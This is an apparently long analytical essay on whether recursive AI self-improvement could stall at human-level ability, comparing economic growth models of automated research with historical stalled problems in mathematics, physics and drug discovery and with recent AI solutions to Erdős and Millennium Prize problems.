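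The condition for avoiding this kind of stall takes one line to derive. Let F(1) be the number of discoveries within human reach. Once people have made all of them, a = F(1), so the next agents reach β(F(1) − ā), and they get past people only if

β(F(1) − ā) > 1

Applied to the step past human level, the shortfall claim means that this inequality is false. In all three cases, some discoveries are beyond human ability. They cause a stall at human level only in the second case, where people can't build an agent capable enough to make them.

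In the third case, the agents surpass people but then stall because there are no discoveries between 1.1 and 1.3. An observer would have had no warning, since reach rose by 0.075 in each of two successive generations and then stopped rising. The stall also depends on the width of the gap. If the gap ended at 1.19, the agents at 1.20 would find a few discoveries beyond it, and progress would resume.

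Cunningham and Shetty give a different condition for self-sustaining progress: β times the density of discoveries near the agents' current height must be greater than 1. The second case meets this condition, since β is 1.2 and the density is 1, yet it stalls. The condition only means that a small increase in reach would produce a larger increase in the next generation. It doesn't guarantee that the agents are tall enough for their successors to be taller than they are. If agents with a reach of 1.5 arrived from elsewhere, their discoveries would support a next generation with a reach of only 1.44. They would need to start above 1.8 for progress to sustain itself. With β at 1.5, agents working alone would need to start above only 0.9. A fairly small decrease in β, from 1.5 to 1.2, therefore raises the feedback threshold from just below human level to far above it.

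The recursive version also bears on the parity claim, because it shows that agents that start far below parity can overtake people without further human help. Suppose that β is 1.5 and that people stop work for good after finding half of the discoveries at every height they can reach. The first agents have a reach of only 0.3, but they can make the discoveries that people missed below that height, which raises the next generation's reach to 0.525. The seventh generation overtakes people. If β is 1.2, agents get stuck at a reach of 0.6 and never achieve parity, but they still raise the share discovered from 50 to 80 per cent.

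Nobody has measured β, ā or how discoveries are distributed by height. Cunningham and Shetty call the recursive version a proof of concept, and their main conclusion is that agents will improve themselves if there are enough easy discoveries. The examples show that the result also depends on discoveries higher up, which nobody can count before making them.

### A single stock of ideas

Most other models go back to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

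rate of new ideas = δ·L^p·A^(1−q)

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent p is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate or hinder each other's work. If q is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, so a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller and smaller percentage to it each year.

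Like the earlier formula for AI research labour, this equation rules out an ability threshold from the start, so fitting it to data can't show whether one exists. If q is 2, for example, raising A a thousandfold takes roughly a million times as much research in total. That may be unaffordable, but in this equation adding researchers of the same ability always helps.

Cunningham and Shetty show how to translate their model into these terms. Human effort then behaves as it does in Jones's equation, while extra spending on agents brings smaller and smaller percentage gains, eventually almost none. In both models, people can reach every discovery given enough time, and the models differ only in how they treat agents.

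Economists apply Jones's equation to automated research by letting AI do the work of the L researchers. If the hardware is fixed and the AI becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + p − q, and if p is larger than q, growth speeds up without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this is a "labour explosion", because the researchers in the equation become more numerous, not more intelligent. The model is therefore conservative if intelligence would also rise, but it does not account for any step that is beyond human-level researchers, however many there are.

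Forethought explains the feedback with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, because the number of researchers exactly doubles.

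The usual summary of this race is a number, r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines it as the number of times output doubles when the total research put in so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Jones's equation, r is p divided by q. Suppose that software takes a month to double when AI first takes over the research. With r at 3, the later doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better within a year, so there could be a large surge just after parity even if progress is slowing.

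The size of the surge depends on how many copies a company could run. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a company with enough hardware to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. It guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. However, the first AI to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to equal one second of a person's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Such a system wouldn't count as having reached parity until it needed much less computation, and the jump in progress would be spread over the time it took to make that reduction.

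Historical estimates of r are about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a common type of optimisation problem), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image-recognition estimate could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 2.4, and it measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, though their average ability may have changed. All these estimates count only reductions in the computing needed to do the same thing. Forethought adjusts them upwards because new capabilities also matter and because several kinds of improvement multiply together, and arrives at roughly 1 to 4 for today's AI software.

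All of the estimates come from work by human researchers on problems where they were making progress, so they give some evidence of how quickly ideas get harder to find in that range. Evaluating the shortfall claim would require knowing whether r falls to zero further on, and whether it would do so for people but not for a more intelligent system. A model with a single r for everyone can't represent that difference between people and the system.

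### Whether compute limits automated research

Another weakness of Forethought's historical data is that researchers' compute grew throughout the period. If this growth led to many of their discoveries, AI researchers on fixed hardware would do worse than the data suggests.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs its own experiment, a thousand times as many researchers with the same compute would achieve nothing extra. If research output instead grows with the square root of labour times the square root of compute, they would make research about 32 times faster. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth by looking at how AI companies' use of labour and compute changed with relative prices. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues in writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,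 which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

Forethought gives several reasons to think AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more experiments. Researchers can learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plenty of labour, they could check each experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also work more on methods that need little compute, such as writing better instructions for existing models.

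On the other hand, growing compute may have kept renewing the supply of easy discoveries. Each time models became much larger, researchers could try things nobody had been able to test at that size. They would lose this advantage if the hardware stopped growing. Forethought weighs these considerations together and lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The new range includes values that would produce a clear fizzle and values that would produce a clear explosion. The adjustment is a judgement, and nobody has measured r on fixed compute.

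A 2025 analysis by Hans Gundlach and others makes the problem look harder. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some advances may therefore be useful only with a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute is 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing.

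But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement could still happen on fixed compute, though researchers would have to look for different algorithms.

If progress slowed after companies automated their research, they would need a more capable researcher, according to the apple-picking model. If compute were the problem, they would need more chips, and a more capable researcher would help only by getting more out of each experiment. AI companies could test the effect of compute by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such a test cheaper.

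### The elasticity condition

Forethought's model starts after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead study how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They ask whether AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure progress in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance.

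Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Higher efficiency affects the rate of further improvements directly, usually because the easier ones have gone. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Progress speeds up by itself if

(elasticity of improvements to efficiency) + (elasticity of improvements to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

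The sum has to exceed 1 because growth speeds up only if a one per cent rise in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than one per cent. If the direct effect were 0.3, for example, the effect through AI would have to exceed 0.7. Human-level ability is not part of the condition.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. They estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For progress to speed up by itself, a 4.5-point gain must more than double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent more research productivity per index point.

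The estimate of what AI adds now is based on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the 15 per cent needed. The staff would have had to report about a tenfold gain to reach 15 per cent.

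The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and research depends on more than labour. Technical workers in a different survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. But the condition depends on what the next point would add, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more than the last. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those would have added 15 per cent.

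The 15 per cent is uncertain too. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, an estimate that covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for training as a whole, which would lower the requirement to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would then be enough. If research effort has instead been growing tenfold a year while efficiency triples, the requirement rises to about 32 per cent. Outsiders don't know how much companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

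Two members of the group, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and "a first draft". They say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. The parity claim is about this same link. The best-measured part of the calibration is the relation between compute and test scores, but we can infer little from it about how much research a system with a given score can do. So the comparison of 9 with 15 per cent is weak evidence that AI progress hasn't yet become self-sustaining, and it doesn't show how far away that point is.

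The condition can hold for a while and then fail, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If training depends on two programs that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute can't fall by more than half. Progress would speed up and then stall until someone improved the other program. The stall would support the shortfall claim only if people couldn't improve that program either. Otherwise, it would be an ordinary bottleneck.

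### Feedback that can start at any level

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists do for the spread of a disease. It is

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity (it is unrelated to the a in the apple-picking model), χ is the fraction of that potential that remains after testing, approval and use in the next system, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1.

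If a is 3, σ is 2 and χ is 0.5, then R is 0.75. If the company gets better at testing and using what its AI produces, and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the company crosses the feedback threshold with the same AI. It could also fail to cross the threshold with much better AI if research were getting harder just as quickly. Hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress in the basic model but leaves R unchanged, so fast progress isn't evidence that R is above 1.

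Burtsev runs the model with different values of a. On his scale, current AI is at 0, human level at 0.5, superhuman level at 0.8, and the limit of the present approach at 1. The second column below follows from his formula for R.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Capability at which R is above 1 | Years to the human-level mark | Further years to the superhuman mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 24 | 72 |
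| 0.5 | Never | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 3, the self-amplifying period begins and ends well before AI reaches human level, yet it still almost halves the wait for human-level AI. Nothing special happens at human level in any of the rows. This is only limited evidence against the parity claim, because Burtsev chose smooth curves for χ and σ. If he had put a jump at 0.5, the results would have shown one. The years in the table are not forecasts, because he set the 24 years to match surveys of experts and says that there are no direct estimates of a, of σ or of how χ changes with capability.

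R can also be above 1 for a whole field even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose each of three companies has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gets another 0.3 from each of the other two through papers, staff who change jobs and shared software. R for the three together is then 1.2. Measuring R inside one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through several.

In Burtsev's model, σ grows without bound and R falls to zero as AI approaches the limit of the present approach. A scientific breakthrough can then move the limit outwards and start another period of fast progress. The model doesn't specify who makes the breakthrough or how able they must be, so someone who believes the shortfall claim can accept the model and still say that people won't be able to make the next breakthrough.

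### The time each generation takes

Burtsev also finds that a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the improvement's effect can at most double every six months. For faster growth, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes this point further by including a generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. Somebody has to train, test and start using a new AI system before its gains in capability can feed back into research. Most models instead treat improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain fed back immediately.

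If capability starts at 1 and grows continuously at a yearly rate equal to its own square, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If improvements arrive once a year instead, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years, but it is finite at every date. Capability stays finite under any growth rule if each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time.

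Capability can become infinite by some date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then think twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many take four years altogether. But if generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, like the sum that Yampolskiy mentions, and there is no singularity, however much each generation improves on the last.

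Forethought thinks that training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. A company that made training 30 times more efficient could use part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time, and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would keep shortening training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that generation times would eventually stop falling. An AI might improve the software around itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new method of making chips can take decades. The fast feedback loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slow loops also continued.

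This makes a true singularity unlikely, though few people who use these models expected one. The paper's more useful result is about when progress would speed up. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall from human speeds towards machine speeds, and the growth rate rises. Once generation times stop falling, growth may settle at a steady but much faster rate, and later slow down as AI approaches some limit. Most of the acceleration would then happen before full automation. That fits poorly with the parity claim, in which matching people sets off the acceleration. Progress after parity could still be many times faster than before. At ten times the human rate, for example, AI would make a decade's worth of human progress every year.

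Progress could eventually stop at any level above the starting point. The paper lists several possible limits, including the best that any neural network could do and a lack of training data in some fields. It also allows for a stall well below these limits, caused by shortcomings in the AI that began the process. This is close to the case where AI matches human researchers but lacks the ability needed for further progress. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a stall is.

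The paper also cautions that measuring the elasticity today can't settle whether growth will continue to a singularity, because that depends on every later level of capability and the measurement covers only a small range. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but growth could slow later, as in the apple-picking example with a gap, and an elasticity below 1 is some evidence against, but it could rise. The paper therefore recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. It suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on tasks with answers a computer can check.

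## Stalled problems in mathematics and science

None of these models can show whether some discovery is beyond human ability, because their builders have to assume an answer. Mathematics, physics and medicine provide real cases of able people getting stuck on a problem for decades, and in one case for centuries. If they got stuck because they weren't intelligent enough, the same could happen to AI researchers.

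A stalled problem is good evidence for an ability threshold only if it meets four conditions. Strong researchers must have worked on it for a long time, since otherwise it may only have lacked attention. They must have had the data and instruments they needed. Proposed answers must be easy to check, because researchers who can't recognise a right answer may already have one. And the solution must have come from a more able person or system with no other advantage. This last condition is very hard to meet, because years usually pass between the failures and the success, and other people make discoveries in the meantime. An unsolved problem can't meet it, however hopeless the problem looks.

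### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that, among positive whole numbers, no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on for every higher power. He claimed to have a proof, but nobody has found it. Leonhard Euler proved the theorem for cubes in the eighteenth century, and Ernst Kummer proved it for a large class of powers in the nineteenth. In 1908, a German bequest funded a prize of 100,000 marks for a full proof, and people submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year. By 1993, computers had confirmed the theorem for every power up to four million. Andrew Wiles announced a general proof that year, a referee found a gap in it, and Wiles closed the gap in 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

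The problem meets the first three conditions well enough, although experts took months to check the proof. It fails the fourth. Wiles's proof is about elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of cubic equation, and modular forms, which are functions with a high degree of symmetry. In the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to suspect that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form. Gerhard Frey suggested in the 1980s that a counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve too strange to have a matching modular form, and Kenneth Ribet proved this in 1986. Wiles then proved enough of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture to establish Fermat's theorem. He also relied on a theorem that Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved around 1980 and on a theory that Barry Mazur developed later that decade.

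Wiles need not have been cleverer than Euler to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because he had theory that Euler lacked. Developing that theory took several generations, and most of the mathematicians who contributed weren't working on Fermat's problem. Someone who had hired every mathematician in Europe in 1750 would probably have failed, and the failure would have looked like strong evidence that the proof required more than human ability. A vastly more intelligent mathematician might have invented all the missing theory alone, so greater ability might have shortened the wait, but human ability turned out to be enough.

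Only a proof or a counterexample could settle Fermat's problem, but an AI company that can't find one improvement can look for another. Famous unsolved problems are also a biased sample, because people remember them for being hard.

### P versus NP

Checking a completed sudoku is easy, but completing one seems much harder, especially if the grid is enormous. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. In 1971, Stephen Cook asked whether the two classes are the same. Most experts think they aren't (88 per cent in a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch), but no one has proved it.

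Researchers have proved that many of the obvious methods can't work. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of some particular kind. They found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. Many standard arguments work whichever oracle the computers have, so they can't settle whether P equals NP.

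Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a second barrier in the 1990s. Researchers had been trying to show that certain problems need large circuits. A typical proof uses a property that is easy to test for and that most functions have, then shows that no function with a small circuit has it. But such a property would also let people tell random functions from the imitations that cryptographers use. If strong cryptography is possible, proofs of this kind can't separate P from NP. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a third barrier, which showed that the algebraic methods that had got around the first barrier can't separate P from NP either.

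A mind a thousand times as able as ours would also fail if it used these methods. It might find a method that avoids the barriers sooner than we would, but people can find such methods too. Ryan Williams got past all three barriers in 2010, though only for a much easier question. Progress on the main question has been tiny. One way to prove that P and NP differ would be to show that some NP problem of size n needs circuits whose size grows faster than any fixed power of n. As of 2022, the highest minimum circuit size proven for any NP problem was about 3.1 times n.

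Strong researchers have worked on P versus NP for half a century. The problem needs no data, and experts could check a proposed proof. It therefore comes closer than Fermat's theorem did to being a problem stalled by a lack of ability. However, it is still unsolved, so nobody knows what solving it would take. The usual axioms of mathematics may even be unable to settle it, in which case no amount of ability would help.

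### Quantum gravity

Since the 1930s, physicists have tried to combine general relativity, their theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes the other forces. When they treat gravity like the other forces, their calculations produce infinities, and removing these requires an endless list of new constants that they could only determine by experiment. The effects they most need to observe should become strong near the Planck energy, which is about a million billion times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Theorists have proposed string theory, loop quantum gravity and other candidates, but physicists have not been able to test which is correct.

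This stall fails both the second and the third condition. If someone has already written down the right theory, nobody can tell. A lack of data doesn't fully explain the stall, though. Albert Einstein arrived at general relativity in 1915 with very few observations to guide him, and an abler physicist might get more out of the existing data. Some physicists hope to test in a laboratory whether gravity can put two tiny masses into a shared quantum state. If the test works and the theory then advances, a better instrument will have ended the stall.

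AI researchers rarely have this problem, because they can test most ideas on a small model. The exceptions are ideas that help only in very large models.

### Drug discovery

Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Over the same period, chemists had become far faster at making and screening molecules, and the cost of reading DNA had collapsed.

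Scannell and colleagues gave several explanations. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, which stay on sale as cheap generics. Regulators became more cautious over the decades. Companies responded to competition by adding staff and money. They also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which may be a poor guide to what a drug does in a patient. Greater ability might have helped with this last problem, since researchers who understood disease better would choose better proteins to target. But they would still have to test those choices in clinical trials, which take years, and about nine in ten of the drugs that enter trials fail.

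The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) attributes much of this change to better information about the causes of disease. A 2024 analysis in *Nature* by Eric Minikel and colleagues supports this explanation. It found that drugs with genetic evidence behind them were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as those without it. New data therefore seem to have done more to end the decline than more capable researchers did. Drug discovery also never stalled completely, since companies kept producing new drugs throughout the decline, though at rising cost.

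### Gradual decline and walls

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, reported similar declines across the economy. Most models of AI progress use an equation that Jones wrote. The economists measured research productivity by dividing an output's growth rate by the amount of research behind it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. For semiconductors, the output was the number of transistors on a chip, which kept doubling about every two years. By 2014, each doubling took about 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 7 per cent a year. For the United States economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

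These figures are not evidence that researchers had reached the limit of their ability. An 18-fold increase over roughly 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the amount of research per year had stopped growing, each doubling would have taken 14 per cent longer than the last. After ten more doublings, the wait would have risen from two years to nearly eight, but chips would still have been improving. If the next doubling had instead required more ability than any researcher had, hiring more researchers would not have produced it.

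The decline also depends on how research productivity is defined. If it meant the number of transistors added to a chip per researcher, it would have risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues also did not measure researchers' ability directly. If the industry had to hire less able people as it grew, productivity could have fallen without ideas becoming harder to find.

An overall trend can stay smooth even when one method stops improving. For decades, chip makers increased both the number of transistors on a chip and the speed of their processors, which rose from a few million cycles a second to more than three billion. In the mid-2000s, faster chips became too hot, and speeds have risen only modestly since. The makers put several processors on each chip instead, and the number of transistors kept climbing. The obstacle was physical, so more intelligence helped only in finding a way around it.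 If one method in AI research stops improving, the overall trend may hardly show it.

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, which might make discovery increasingly hard for humans in particular. People can respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly, or working in larger teams. Jones found signs of all three among American inventors. For example, their age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and their average team size by about 17 per cent.

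This burden would gradually slow progress for a long time, but it could eventually nearly stop it. If reaching the frontier took an entire career, nobody would have time to go past it. Teams can delay this by dividing up the knowledge, unless a discovery requires one person to notice a connection between two distant specialities. Better textbooks and simpler theories also reduce what people have to learn. At 0.6 years a decade, the problem is centuries away. An AI system that has already read most of the literature in every field doesn't face this burden in the same form, so it might make some discoveries that people can't, even if it were no better at reasoning.

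### Open problems that AI has solved

In the older cases, too much changed between the failures and the success for anyone to isolate the effect of ability. AI allows a better test, because models of different ability can attempt the same problem within weeks of each other, using the same tools and published mathematics.

Many of AI's early successes were on problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. He posed hundreds, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. The solutions were often simple variations on well-known techniques, and those problems had stayed unsolved mostly for lack of attention.

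The mathematician Terence Tao had a similar view in remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote. He said that AI had been very good at solving the easiest of the long tail of problems. By his count, it had helped solve about fifty, with about six hundred still open. He compared AI tools to machines let loose in a mountain range that can jump two metres high, higher than any person. They either reach the top of the lowest walls or fail, and they have been bad at producing partial progress for others to build on. Human mathematicians usually climb in stages. On this view, an AI can get further than people in a single attempt but not as far over a long project. Tao expected the next big advance in models to bring a few more problems within reach.

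Tao has also explained why it's hard to judge ability from these announcements. Companies announce their successes and not their failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost, or how much human mathematicians helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Scientific American found an example of this among ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. According to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If so, those two problems resemble Fermat's Last Theorem in that an idea needed to solve them had only recently become available.

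Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom tried to create fairer conditions. From 652 open Erdős problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. Most had already received a great deal of attention. Five AI models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

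OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
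| 74 | Can a network that is extremely close to needing only two colours need infinitely many? | No, three are enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from n whole numbers have many more than log n different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a network with more than a certain number of links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
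| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as the exponent in a certain law about networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On problems 74 and 126, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. The four other models failed in all eight of theirs. If each of those eight attempts had had a one in two chance of success, the probability of all of them failing would have been only 1 in 256. This is good evidence that the success rate at a fixed price rises steeply with ability. It is weaker evidence of a hard minimum, because nobody gave the older models a hundred times the budget. The older models may also have had trouble writing Lean, which is a separate skill from finding the argument.

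People may still have had the ability to solve these problems. Problem 548 had been open since 1962, and mathematicians had proved many special cases of it. Astra's proof of the full conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant", counts the same set of arrangements in two ways and compares the totals. Mathematicians use that technique all the time, so they could surely have found the proof. Since they hadn't in over sixty years, their chance of finding it in any given year was presumably small. Problem 571 may be different, because Bloom thinks its proof is the most difficult of the five and says that people will need some time to understand it properly.

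Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without success. Its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 2 per cent, but about three attempts at each problem are too few to show that any particular problem was beyond its ability. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

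That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI has not made public. Many include Lean proofs, which should rule out mistakes in the reasoning as long as the Lean statement matches the problem. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still need to work out how much of the correct work is new. The release also isn't a controlled comparison with Astra, because Epoch's limit of $300 and one attempt did not apply.

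### Famous problems

Lack of attention can't explain why most of the Millennium Prize Problems stayed unsolved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Until 2026, mathematicians had solved only one.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the prize questions is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians had been stuck on this for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official rules allow. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. OpenAI used the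 same unreleased model that later wrote the 722 manuscripts.

Three days later, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. It also said it would take its time over the review, and its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years. The version without an outside force is less certain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a paper on it on 20 November, but left out a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step.

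OpenAI's system had several advantages over earlier mathematicians besides any difference in ability. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which is very roughly 100 billion words. A mathematician who wrote 5,000 words every working day would need about 80,000 years to write that much. OpenAI's researchers also directed the effort, giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem and later passing useful ideas between groups. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The absence of a result on P versus NP therefore doesn't mean much, since agents may have worked on it for only a few days.

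Rumour may have helped too. OpenAI started the project after hearing that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and people spend more readily on a problem they believe is solvable. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complained that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort before the original researchers can finish. The rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on related equations, which built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was released, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

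Someone would have to run 10,000 copies of a weaker model on the same problem to separate the effect of the model's ability from the effect of the number of copies. OpenAI reports no such run. It says it attempted the problem partly because the new model had performed so much better than earlier ones, which suggests that ability mattered, but its account doesn't show how much.

Another Millennium problem shows more clearly what extra researchers could have done. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the first part of the problem is to show that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI announced a proof of this part in October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof declared themselves satisfied in November, though they said they did not claim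 to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, this was a shortage of people with a rare level of ability, so hiring ten average mathematicians might not have helped. He is less hopeful about the second part of the problem, the mass gap, because he thinks there is no comparable earlier work to build on. He guesses a solution is "pretty far off".

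The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), having checked the proof with several independent programs. Nobody has yet read the whole argument, and the Clay institute's two-year rule applies here too.

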